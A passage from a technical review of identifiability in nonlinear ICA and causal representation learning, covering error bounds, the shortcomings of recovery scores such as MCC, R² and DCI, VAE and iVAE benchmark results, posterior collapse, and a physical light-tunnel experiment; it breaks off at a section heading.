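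$$\Theta^p = \int \Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(J_f(z),\,SO(d)\big)^p + \operatorname{dist}\big(J_f(z)^{-1},\,SO(d)\big)^p\Big]\,dz,$$

where $SO(d)$ is the set of rotations and $p > 1$. For a local isometry $\Theta$ is zero, after flipping one axis if necessary.

The proof uses a theorem from the study of elastic materials. If the derivative of a map is close to some rotation at every point, then the whole map is close to a single rotation plus a shift. The nearest rotation can't change much from place to place, because that would distort the space in between. For example, the spiral map shears a small square at distance 1 from the origin by about 1.6 times its width. A gentler spiral that shears less also turns the points less.

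Among all models that reproduce the data, one then chooses the one whose inverse is as nearly isometric as possible. Its code equals a rotation of the latent variables plus a shift and a nonlinear remainder, whose size is at most proportional to $\Theta$. Linear ICA can undo the rotation even though the remainder is present, if the latent variables are independent and suitably non-Gaussian. The final bound is

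$$\mathrm{MCC} \;\ge\; 1 - C\,\Theta^2 .$$

The square appears because a small error lowers correlation roughly in proportion to the square of the error's size. If a component equals its latent variable plus an unrelated error with a tenth of the variable's standard deviation, the correlation is still 0.995. Halving the distance from isometry therefore divides the bound on the loss by four.

The bound holds only when $\Theta$ is small enough, and the constant $C$ is unknown. The latent variables must also fill a bounded, connected region without gaps. The guarantee applies only to the specially chosen model, and finding that model is a difficult optimisation problem. Other models that fit equally well may have entirely wrong codes. Buchholz and Schölkopf also assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly, so their result doesn't cover slightly wrong assumptions combined with a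 finite sample.

An analyst also cannot verify that $\Theta$ is small, because it describes the true mixing function and not the fitted one. In the VAE experiment, the identity map is a perfect isometry and fits the observations almost perfectly, but the true mixing function was a spiral. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the process that generates the data. Buchholz and Schölkopf give one argument for it, which is that certain random functions from a few latent variables to very many measurements become closer to isometric as the number of measurements grows. The camera is not such a function, because moving the cup by a centimetre changes far more of the picture when the cup is close to the lens.

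### Measurements that remain dependent

Some proofs also make an assumption about noise that often fails. They split the measurements into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent given the latent variables. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, give the example of a chest X-ray where the latent variable is the state of the patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease, and it affects many regions of the image, so those regions remain dependent even among patients whose cancer is in the same state.

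If the blocks were independent given the latent variables, one could use the data to compute an operator (the counterpart of a matrix for functions) whose eigenvalues distinguish the latent values. The remaining dependence between blocks shifts these eigenvalues. Li and colleagues bound the shift by $\kappa P$, where $P$ limits the size of the disturbance and $\kappa \ge 1$ grows as the first block of measurements becomes less informative about the latent variables. Eigenvalues of 0.2 and 0.5 stay distinguishable if each shifts by at most 0.1, but might not if each can shift by 0.2.

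As long as the eigenvalues stay apart, the latent variables are still exactly identifiable up to an invertible function of the whole vector. That condition is hard to satisfy for a continuous latent variable, because neighbouring values have nearly the same eigenvalue and leave no gap. For cases where it fails, a second theorem bounds the distance between the code and the nearest invertible function of the latent variables:

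$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa P + \hat\kappa \hat P}{c},$$

where the hats mark the same quantities in the fitted model, and $c$ measures how strongly a change in the latent variables alters the distribution of the second block. Both $\kappa$ and $P$ depend on the true latent variables, so an analyst cannot calculate the bound from the data alone.

Li and colleagues' method models the dependent noise explicitly. On synthetic data that violate the independence assumption, it recovered the latent variables better than an iVAE and several other methods did. However, its approximate guarantee allows any mixing among the latent variables. To separate them, Li and colleagues need the exact result, independent latent variables and structural sparsity, and they leave an approximate version for single components to future work. So when the eigenvalues overlap, a doctor could know that the code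 as a whole nearly determines the patient's condition but have no guarantee that any one component tracks the cancer.

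## How recovery is scored, and when the scores mislead

In a simulation, researchers know the true latent variables, so they can compare a code with them directly. Most reduce the comparison to a single score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning at the main machine-learning venues between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on the coefficient of determination ($R^2$) and two on DCI, a family of disentanglement scores.

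### MCC by hand

Suppose someone simulates photographs of the cup, trains a model, and correlates every latent variable with every component:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Brightness | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

To compute MCC, one drops the signs, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages over the pairs:

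$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac1d\,\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^d \big|\operatorname{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

Three variables can be paired with three components in six ways. Pairing them in order gives $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4$. Pairing distance with component 2, brightness with component 1 and colour with component 3 gives $0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.4$, and no other pairing exceeds 1.5. The MCC is therefore $2.4/3 = 0.80$.

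Two perfect components and a third with a correlation of only 0.4 would also have an MCC of 0.80. The score leaves out the six unmatched cells, although the 0.5 between component 1 and colour is a sign that component 1 is entangled.

With ordinary (Pearson) correlations, an MCC of exactly 1 means that every component is a rescaled and possibly shifted latent variable. Only linear componentwise transformations leave this score unchanged, although *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes it as unaffected by componentwise transformations in general. Cubing a Gaussian latent variable, for example, lowers the correlation to 0.77. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* avoids this problem by using rank (Spearman) correlations. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) instead fits a small network to each matched pair on half of the data, to undo the nonlinear transformation,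 and computes the correlations on the other half.

### Scores from a probe

$R^2$ is the share of a latent variable's variance that a probe can predict from the whole code. If $\tilde z$ is the prediction,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\big[(z - \tilde z)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(z)} .$$

With a linear probe, an average $R^2$ of 1 means that the code determines the latent variables up to a linear indeterminacy, so single components may still be entangled. With a sufficiently flexible probe, even a nonlinear mixture scores 1, so the score shows only whether the code as a whole contains the latent variables. Li and colleagues follow the usual practice of using MCC for single components and $R^2$ for groups of them.

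DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, relate these scores to identifiability. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe. The other two scores use a table of importances $W_{ij}$, which measure how much component $i$ contributes to predicting latent variable $j$. The importances for each latent variable add up to 1. The disentanglement of a component is

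$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^d P_{ij}\log_d P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_k W_{ik}} .$$

A component's disentanglement score is 1 if the component helps to predict only one latent variable, and 0 if it helps to predict all of them equally. The overall score is an average that weights each component by its total importance. Completeness is scored for each latent variable, and is highest when only one component helps to predict it.

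Suppose a code has components $\hat z_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $\hat z_2 = z_2 + 0.5z_1$. Solving for the first latent variable gives $z_1 = \tfrac43\hat z_1 - \tfrac23\hat z_2$. If importance is measured by coefficient size, component 1 has two thirds of the importance for $z_1$ and, by symmetry, one third for $z_2$. The formula then gives $D_1 = 0.08$, and component 2 has the same score.

The table compares this code with three others, for two independent standard Gaussian latent variables:

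| Code | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | $R^2$ (linear probe) | Disentanglement (linear probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1,\ z_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1^3,\ z_2^3$ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| $z_1 + 0.5z_2,\ z_2 + 0.5z_1$ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| $z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2$ | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |

The entangled code in the third row has a higher Pearson MCC than the disentangled one in the second. The cubes have the lowest linear $R^2$ of the four codes, although each of their components depends on a single latent variable.

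Eastwood and colleagues prove that if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, and the code has as many components as there are latent variables, then the code is correct up to permutation and a componentwise function. If the probe is linear and every variable has variance 1, the code is correct up to permutation and sign. The nonlinear result requires an invertible, differentiable probe and an importance measure that is zero only for components the probe doesn't use. Some common measures can also be zero for a component the probe does use, because the contributions of a component that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts can average to zero.

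A high disentanglement score on its own guarantees much less. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives an example with two latent variables in which the second component carries almost no information about either, yet the score is 0.957 because a nearly useless component gets very little weight. In another example, each of 11 components has 80% of its importance on its own latent variable and 2% on each of the other ten. The score is only 0.6, although most people would call that code well separated.

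### Codes built to test the scores

A low score after training could mean that the code is bad or that the scoring method is flawed. Joshi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by computing codes from sampled latent variables with known formulas instead of training a model. They usually used 1,000 samples of five variables. Some codes were rescaled or warped copies of the variables. Others mixed the variables, left some out, duplicated them, spread each one over several components, or consisted of random numbers.

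They then checked four properties that a score should have:

| Desired property | MCC | $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation among the latent variables does not change the score | No | Yes | Partly |
| The score is 1 if the code captures everything that can vary freely, and lower otherwise | No | Partly | Partly |
| Extra components do not change the score | No | No | No |
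| A random code scores about 0 | No | Yes | Partly |

None of the scores they tested has all four properties, including several less common ones.

The second property matters when a code omits a latent variable. In these tests, MCC averages only over matched pairs, so a code that kept one latent variable out of ten still scored 1. $R^2$ fell to about 0.1, as it should. But some omissions lose no information. In an electrical circuit, voltage is the product of current and resistance, so a code that contains both doesn't need to include voltage. The probes in these tests did not learn such joint relationships, so the omission still lowered $R^2$. A probe that could learn to multiply would fix this, so the problem is the choice of probe, not $R^2$.

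The paper is inconsistent about how DCI handles missing latent variables. In a proof, disentanglement stays at 1, but in the accompanying plot it falls. The normalisation may explain the difference. The proof gives a missing latent variable a total importance near zero, but Eastwood and colleagues' definition requires its importances to add up to 1, so they are noise spread over all the components.

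Extra components can raise or lower scores. When each latent variable was spread over several components, such as its sine and cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many components as latent variables to about 0.65 with ten times as many, although every latent variable was still fully recoverable. For a linear mixture, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of components grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of latent variables, although the latent variables were still mixed.

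### A higher score for the same mixture

The code $z_1 + 0.5z_2,\ z_2 + 0.5z_1$ also shows why MCC lacks the first property. Let both latent variables have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The covariance of $z_1$ with its component is $1 + 0.5\rho$, and the component's variance is $1.25 + \rho$. By symmetry the other pair has the same correlation, so

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}} .$$

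The score is 0.89 for uncorrelated variables and 0.98 at $\rho = 0.8$. Joshi and colleagues' version includes a third, perfectly recovered variable, which raises both numbers. The score never falls below 0.87, and it approaches 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1.

Strongly correlated variables are nearly interchangeable, so adding some of one to the other changes little. The mixture may be good enough for prediction under the same conditions. But if the component matched to $z_1$ is $z_1 + 0.5z_2$, raising $z_2$ by one unit while holding $z_1$ fixed raises the component by half a unit, whatever the correlation was in the original data. A reader who takes the component for $z_1$ would report a change in $z_1$ that did not happen.

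The disentanglement score from an unpenalised linear probe is 0.08 for every $\rho$ between −1 and 1, because the formula that recovers $z_1$ from the code doesn't depend on $\rho$. Joshi and colleagues count such low scores for entangled codes as false negatives, since the code keeps all the information. That is fair if the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a matrix, but the low score is correct if the theorem guarantees separate components.

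### What a random code scores by chance

Two unrelated variables almost always have some correlation in a finite sample, typically about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples. MCC takes the absolute values and then selects the best matches, which turns this noise into a positive score. For $m$ random components and far fewer latent variables, Joshi and colleagues estimate the expected score at roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}},$$

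with the natural logarithm. They report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there are half as many components as samples, and warn that MCC is unreliable when $m/n$ exceeds about 0.1.

Their formula doesn't support a threshold on this ratio:

| Components ($m$) | Samples ($n$) | $m/n$ | Approximate score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
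| 4,096 | 1,700 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The chance score depends directly on the sample size but only on the logarithm of the number of components, $m$. Keeping it below 0.1 takes about $200\log m$ samples, or roughly 460 for ten components and 1,660 for 4,096. The proposed threshold is too lenient for small codes and too strict for large ones.

The paper does not state the sample size behind the 0.83, but readers can infer it from the formula's values, which the paper lists beside the measured scores. For ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, these values are 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68, which are consistent with ten components and 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. If the number of components was always ten, the ratio changed only when the sample size did, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

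A sample of 20 is too large to explain a score of 0.83. With ten components, the best chance correlation for each latent variable would average only about 0.4. Four samples could explain the score, because the correlation between two unrelated Gaussian variables is then equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and matching ten variables to ten others gives roughly 0.8. For scores that need a probe, Joshi and colleagues hold out 20% of the data for testing, which is four of the 20 samples, and perhaps they computed MCC on that part too. Either way, the 0.83 reflects a tiny sample and is weak evidence about a code with thousands of components and samples.

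Analysts can measure the chance score without a formula by shuffling the latent variables among the samples, which breaks their link to the code, and computing MCC again. They can also remove most of the selection effect by fitting the alignment on half of the samples and computing MCC on the other half, as *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) does. For a random code and 100 held-out samples, the expected score is then only about 0.08.

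The ratio of components to samples affects $R^2$ if the analyst evaluates a linear probe on its own training data. With 50 random components and 100 samples, $R^2$ is about 0.5. On held-out data, a random code scores around zero or below. DCI needs more data than MCC. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, it stabilized only at about 500 samples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses far more, with 10,000 samples to train the probe and 5,000 to test it.

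### Latent variables that cause one another

Causal relations between latent variables produce correlations, so they can inflate scores in the same way. Suppose someone turns up the lamp as the cup moves away, so that brightness is $z_2 = 2z_1 + e$, where $z_1$ is the distance, $e$ is independent noise, and $z_1$ and $e$ both have variance 1. A component equal to $z_1$ then has an $R^2$ of 0.8 for brightness, although it contains no information about the lamp beyond what the distance implies. Yao and colleagues conclude that $R^2$ measures predictability, not identifiability. By the formula above, the MCC of a mixture of causally related variables reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation, although Yao and colleagues argue that it would be 1.

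Their alternative is the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX. For each latent variable and each component, it tests whether the two are independent given all the other latent variables. The results form a table of ones (dependent) and zeros (no dependence found). T-MEX is the number of cells in which this table differs from the one the theorem predicts, so lower is better. Because of false alarms, even a perfect code may not score 0. If the tests have a 5% false-alarm rate and never miss a dependence, a perfect code's expected score is at most 0.1 when the predicted table has two zeros.

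In the mixed code above, the first component still varies with $z_2$ when $z_1$ is fixed. With enough data, the test can detect this whether the correlation is 0 or 0.8.

Yao and colleagues tried the score on three causally related latent variables and a method that, in theory, recovers $z_1$ alone. They compared a fully trained model, a model stopped after 51 training steps, and a corrupted copy of the trained component, to which they had added $0.2z_2 - 0.1z_3$. These are averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples:

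| Component | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $z_1$ | $R^2$ for $z_2$ | $R^2$ for $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The fully trained component predicts $z_2$ and $z_3$ well only because they depend on $z_1$. An analyst who looked at $R^2$ alone might conclude that this component mixes all three variables and that the corrupted component is cleaner. Yao and colleagues also used components to adjust for $z_1$ when estimating a causal effect, and those with a higher T-MEX led to more biased estimates.

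They found a similar pattern in videos of ants, where the latent variable was whether an ant was grooming and human annotators provided the true labels. Of 2,400 classifiers, they kept those with accuracy above 80% and tested whether the predictions depended on the experimental treatment given the true label. The classifiers that showed no such dependence gave less biased estimates of the treatment's effect.

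T-MEX counts mismatches but doesn't measure their size. The corrupted component has a worse score than the barely trained one, although it is much closer to $z_1$. With a large enough sample, even a trivial leak counts as a full mismatch, and with a small sample the tests may miss a serious leak. No valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence, so the result also depends on which test the analyst chooses.

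Recovering the correct causal graph cannot replace any of these scores. Yao and colleagues built 100 codes in which one component mixed two latent variables, and a standard causal-discovery method still found the correct graph in 77 of them.

### What a report of recovery should state

The score should match the kind of recovery the theorem guarantees. Pearson MCC suits recovery up to permutation and scaling. For recovery up to permutation and a componentwise function, a paper should use rank correlations or fit a curve to each matched pair. A linear probe is enough only for a claim of linear recovery. Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated latent variables, but a high $R^2$ doesn't show that individual components were recovered.

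When latent variables are correlated, a better option in a simulation is often to train the encoder on the correlated data and then test it on new data with independent latent variables. The mixed code above would then score 0.89 instead of 0.98. The test data should stay within the range of the training data, because otherwise a low score could just mean that the encoder extrapolates badly.

A paper should report the full table of correlations, or at least the lowest correlation among the matched pairs, because an average can hide a latent variable that the model missed. It should also give the numbers of samples, components and latent variables, how strongly the latent variables are correlated, and the score of a shuffled code on the same data. An untrained encoder is a useful second baseline because its output still depends on the photographs and may score well above chance. Readers also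 need to know whether the authors fitted the matching, curves and probes on separate data, how much the score varied between training runs, and whether anyone used the true latent variables to choose the settings or the best run.

A high MCC can make recovery look better than it is. The squared correlation between a component and its latent variable is the share of the component's variance that a linear function of that variable explains. A correlation of 0.95 therefore leaves almost 10% unexplained, and 0.89 leaves about 20%. In the mixed code with independent latent variables, that 20% comes entirely from the wrong variable.

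## Simulations and benchmark images with known latent variables

The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95 in its best-known simulation. In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues generated five latent variables in 40 segments of 1,000 samples and used the segment number as the auxiliary variable. In every segment, each latent variable was Gaussian with mean zero and its own variance, drawn at random between 0.5 and 3. The researchers used a four-layer network to mix the latent variables into five measurements, then added Gaussian noise with variance 0.01.

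An ordinary VAE failed on the same data, as did the β-VAE, which gives the KL term more weight, and the β-TC-VAE, which penalises dependence between components. None of the three uses the segment number, so the comparison mainly measures how much this auxiliary variable helps.

The data met the conditions of the iVAE theorem by design. For five latent variables with changing variances, the theorem requires six segments, and the data had 40, each with independently drawn variances. Khemakhem and colleagues also fixed the decoder's noise variance at its true value, which an analyst with real recordings would not know. They report results for each model at its best settings.

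They illustrated recovery with a smaller example, in which the means and variances of two latent variables changed across five segments, the fewest the theorem allows. They describe the result as correct up to a rotation and a sign flip. The theorem for this case allows only rotations that swap the axes, so a figure that could involve other rotations is weak evidence for it.

### The comparison with time-contrastive learning

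Time-contrastive learning also uses the segment number, so it is a fairer comparison. On noiseless data of the same kind, with 10 to 50 segments, the iVAE recovered the latent variables only slightly better than time-contrastive learning did.

Khemakhem and colleagues then designed a simulation that should be difficult for time-contrastive learning. It had two latent variables, and the mean of the second changed strongly from segment to segment. The first measurement was a nonlinear mixture of both latent variables, and the second measurement was the second latent variable itself. A classifier can therefore predict the segment quite well from the second measurement, without unmixing the first. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments far better than chance but failed to recover the latent variables. The iVAE still recovered them, because it has to model the whole distribution of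 the measurements, including the parts that help little with classification.

This is consistent with the theory of time-contrastive learning, which assumes a perfect classifier. Even here, such a classifier would have to use every difference between the segments' densities. With finite data, once the network had found the easy difference, using the others would have improved its classification only slightly. Khemakhem and colleagues designed this example to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often real recordings contain such a shortcut.

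### Data generated from a method's own assumptions

The simulations show, as the theorem could not, that forty thousand samples and an ordinary optimiser were enough to recover five latent variables, even though the encoder was probably too narrow for the consistency theorem to apply. If the iVAE had failed on these data, there would be little reason to try it on others.

But the simulations are no evidence that brain recordings or gene data satisfy the assumptions, and they are a poor basis for ranking methods. In 2026, the method of Li and colleagues beat the iVAE on two synthetic datasets, each built to satisfy one of their theorems. The iVAE also did poorly on time series that Fokkema and colleagues simulated to suit a different model. Each method won on data that matched its own assumptions, so these results don't help someone choose a method for data of unknown origin.

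Breaking one assumption gradually would be more informative. For example, one could start with variances that change independently, make them change increasingly in step, and record the point at which recovery fails. The theorem predicts failure only when the variances change exactly in step, but with a finite sample, recovery should fail earlier.

### Twelve thousand VAEs on benchmark images

In 2018 Locatello and colleagues tested VAEs without an auxiliary variable on a much larger scale. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The images show simple shapes, toys and cars, and the true latent variables (such as position, size and orientation) are known. Four of the datasets are versions of dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, so the datasets are less varied than their number suggests.

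On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the method. That is true of seed and penalty strength combined, but penalty strength alone added 22 percentage points, less than the choice of method.

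It was also hard to tell which runs were good without the true latent variables, because neither the reconstruction error nor the lower bound on the likelihood was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. In the iVAE simulations, by contrast, settings with a higher bound recovered the latent variables better. One would expect this difference from the theory.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings could be reused. They picked the settings that scored best for one seed, then compared a model trained with those settings and another seed to a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset with the same score, the model with the reused settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen different dataset, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the score changed too.

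As the penalty grew, values sampled from the encoder became less dependent on each other. But people usually read the encoder's means, and those generally became more dependent for all but one of the methods compared.

Later theoretical results are less bleak. Kivva and colleagues showed that an ordinary VAE with an injective ReLU decoder is identifiable up to rotations and reflections of its latent space. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) argues that VAEs perform independent mechanism analysis, which might help explain why some VAEs disentangle at all.

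*I Don't Need u* (2021) studies a VAE that learns a cluster label for each observation and uses it in place of an observed auxiliary variable. Its main test checks whether retrained models agree up to an affine map or a permutation, which tests only statistical identifiability.

### Why estimation can fail in an identifiable model

**A narrow encoder** can make the wrong model look better than the right one. Suppose that, given a photograph, the true posterior of two latent variables is Gaussian with correlation $r$. The best Gaussian with uncorrelated entries then misses it by a KL divergence of

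$$-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2).$$

For $r = 0.8$ this is about 0.51. If that is typical of the photographs, the lower bound for the true model is 0.51 below its log-likelihood for each photograph. A wrong model whose posterior has uncorrelated entries has no such gap, so its lower bound can be higher even if its log-likelihood is up to 0.51 lower per photograph. More data will not help, because the true model has the same gap on every new photograph.

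**Incomplete training** is a different problem. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in practice the loss often levels off just short of the global optimum, and that models with nearly the same loss can differ qualitatively.

*Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* (Kim, Liu and Wei, 2022) reports a simulation in which the iVAE's average MCC over 20 repeats was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.029. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 between repeats, so a single run is a poor guide to how well the model can do.

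The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows **the number of latent variables**. A model with too few components has to leave out or combine some of the latent variables, and the proof doesn't cover a model with too many. Khemakhem and colleagues suggest using the lower bound to choose the number of components. They simulated 80 measurements of 15 latent variables and trained models with 2 to 40 components, and the curve of the bound bent visibly at about 15. The bend may be harder to find on real data, since a latent variable whose effect is small compared with the noise would barely change the bound.

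### Posterior collapse in the iVAE

A collapsed encoder in an ordinary VAE outputs the same prior for every observation. The iVAE has a different prior for each value of the auxiliary variable, so its code can collapse and still vary. Kim, Liu and Wei define collapse in the iVAE as

$$q_\phi(z \mid x, u) = p_\theta(z \mid u) \quad \text{for every observation in the dataset.}$$

Every photograph of the cup taken at night would then have one code, and every photograph taken during the day would have another. The analyst would learn only the time of day, which was already labeled.

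Collapse is tempting for the optimiser because it reduces the KL term to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that, under two conditions on the reconstruction error, some collapsed solution has a lower loss than any given iVAE if the noise is large enough. Part of this result is harmless. Let $x = z + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has mean $\mu(u)$ and variance 1 and the noise has variance $\gamma$. The true posterior mean is

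$$\mu(u) + \frac{x - \mu(u)}{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the posterior mean lies 99% of the way from the prior mean to the observation. With $\gamma = 9$ it lies only 10% of the way, so a nearly collapsed code is close to correct. Collapse is harmful when it happens even though the observation is informative, for example because the user has set the decoder's noise variance too high.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, the covariate-informed iVAE (CI-iVAE), adds a second encoder that doesn't receive $u$. Training mixes the two encoders, with a weight for each observation that makes the lower bound as high as possible. They compared the methods on simulated data in which the latent variables followed three different shapes:

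| Shape | MCC, iVAE | MCC, iVAE code computed without $u$ | MCC, CI-iVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Quadratic | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Two circles | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The middle column suggests that some of the information was lost when the iVAE's encoder applied the prior. Kim and colleagues built this encoder by multiplying a Gaussian that depends only on the observation by the prior for $u$. If the prior is narrow, it dominates the product. For the two circles, the Gaussian alone was almost as good as the one from the CI-iVAE, but multiplying by the prior spoiled it. An analyst with a trained iVAE of this kind could therefore try reading the code before the multiplication.

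The new encoder only partly prevents collapse. It can't reproduce the prior for $u$ exactly if the same observation can occur with different values of $u$. But a picture of a handwritten character nearly determines its label, so an encoder could infer the label and still collapse. Kim and colleagues' test on such pictures would not have revealed this, because it measured the share of the code's variance that lies within labels, and lower values counted as better (0.41 for the CI-iVAE and 0.55 for the iVAE). A fully collapsed code would score zero, the best possible result.

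The brain-imaging data provide stronger evidence of harm. A classifier that had to predict a child's sex from the iVAE's code was wrong 48% of the time, close to guessing. The error rate was 37% with a plain autoencoder's code, 10.5% with the original measurements and 8.6% with the CI-iVAE's code, so the iVAE had lost information about sex that was in the data. The CI-iVAE's low error doesn't show that its components match any process in the brain, since sex was one of the auxiliary variables in training.

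MCC can also be high for a collapsed code. Suppose that three quarters of each latent variable's variance comes from differences between its means for different values of $u$. A code that contains only those means has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ with the latent variables, which many papers would report as a success. Computing the correlations separately within each value of $u$ reveals the collapse. This problem doesn't affect Khemakhem and colleagues' main simulation, because the means there were the same for every value of $u$, so a collapsed code would have scored about zero.

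### Newer benchmarks with realistic images

The pictures in the older benchmarks are very simple. For *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) rendered about 200,000 detailed images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic. The latent variables and the dependencies between them are all known.

Chen and colleagues tested four methods that do not use the true latent variables on three kinds of images: a ball rolling up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it enters a liquid. No method had an average MCC above 0.58. A network trained on the true latent variables reached 0.99, so the images contain the information and an encoder can extract it. They conclude that current methods still fall well short of component-wise recovery.

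The low scores on these scenes are partly due to the benchmark, because many of the latent variables are functions of others. For example, the cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, and the mass and the spring's stiffness determine the compression. Suppose a code has one perfect component for every quantity that varies freely, and its other components are uninformative. This code can't score 1 if the MCC averages over all the listed latent variables. The table compares this code's score with that of Sufficient Change, the method with the highest average. Like the iVAE, Sufficient Change relies on differences between environments.

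| Scene | Latent variables | Freely varying | MCC of a code with only the free ones | MCC of Sufficient Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a slope | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Cylinder and spring | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Light refraction | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The agreement is striking but may be a coincidence, since a code that mixes all the latent variables moderately can have the same average. Only the full table of correlations could distinguish these explanations, and until someone publishes it, the 0.58 is not good evidence that Sufficient Change failed. The evidence is much clearer against a method based on sparsity, which had an average MCC of 0.26. Even its whole code explained only 32% of the variance.

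The methods also recovered the latent variables poorly from video. On a scene of falling objects and one with a robot, the iVAE had an MCC of 0.19 in both, and time-contrastive learning had 0.17 and 0.22. The best of the five methods reached 0.25. The whole codes explained between 49% and 65% of the variance, so they were missing much of the information as well as separating it badly. The physical laws in these scenes also make the latent variables depend on each other, whereas the iVAE theorem requires them to be independent given $u$. The scenes therefore test the iVAE under conditions its theorem doesn't cover, and most users will apply it under such conditions too.

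Chen and colleagues control the simulator, so they can also vary whether the assumptions hold. Sufficient Change requires $2n+1$ environments for $n$ changing latent variables, but the original images had only four views. When the team rendered 40,040 new images of the cylinder with enough views, the cylinder's MCC clearly improved. This comparison supports the theory's emphasis on varied environments more directly than a simulation in which the condition always holds.

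On the images of people, wrong labels harmed recovery more than missing ones. Training on one room instead of four made recovery slightly worse, but training on four rooms with incorrect room labels lowered $R^2$ to −6.77, meaning the mean squared prediction error was almost eight times the variance. A probe that always predicts the average scores about zero, so the probe must have failed too, and this score overstates how bad the code was.

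## A physical experiment with known inputs

A rendered scene contains only the optics and noise that someone programmed into it. Real photographs also contain the optical effects and noise that a rendering leaves out, but the latent variables behind them are usually unknown. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) addresses this problem with a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. A computer sets the lamp and two filters in between, so the latent variables are the settings it sent.

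### The light tunnel

*The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes the original device, which has 41 variables, 32 of them adjustable. The 2025 experiment varies five: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of two polarisers, filters that pass only light vibrating in one direction. The outputs are colour images, readings of infrared and visible light at three points along the tunnel, the current the lamp draws, and a noisy reading of each angle.

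Gamella and colleagues consider this an easy test because the physics is simple. Pixel values rise almost linearly with the three light levels, except in the overexposed centre of the image. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

where the positive constant $\beta_0$ stands for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. The dimming differs a little between colours. A method meant for many kinds of data, they reason, should be able to handle this one.

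The noise is less simple because the lamp controls its brightness by flickering 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera adds its own noise. The balance between these two sources of noise depends on the polariser angles. So the images don't fit the model $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$ with one noise distribution for every $z$. The iVAE proof requires noise of this form to be able to remove it.

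As a control, the team built a deterministic simulator. It computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 other photographs from the tunnel. If a method works on the simulated images but fails on the real ones, the cause is presumably something the simulator leaves out. Noise is the obvious candidate, but the simulator also smooths away some fine reflections near the edge of the images.

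### Whether an image reveals both angles

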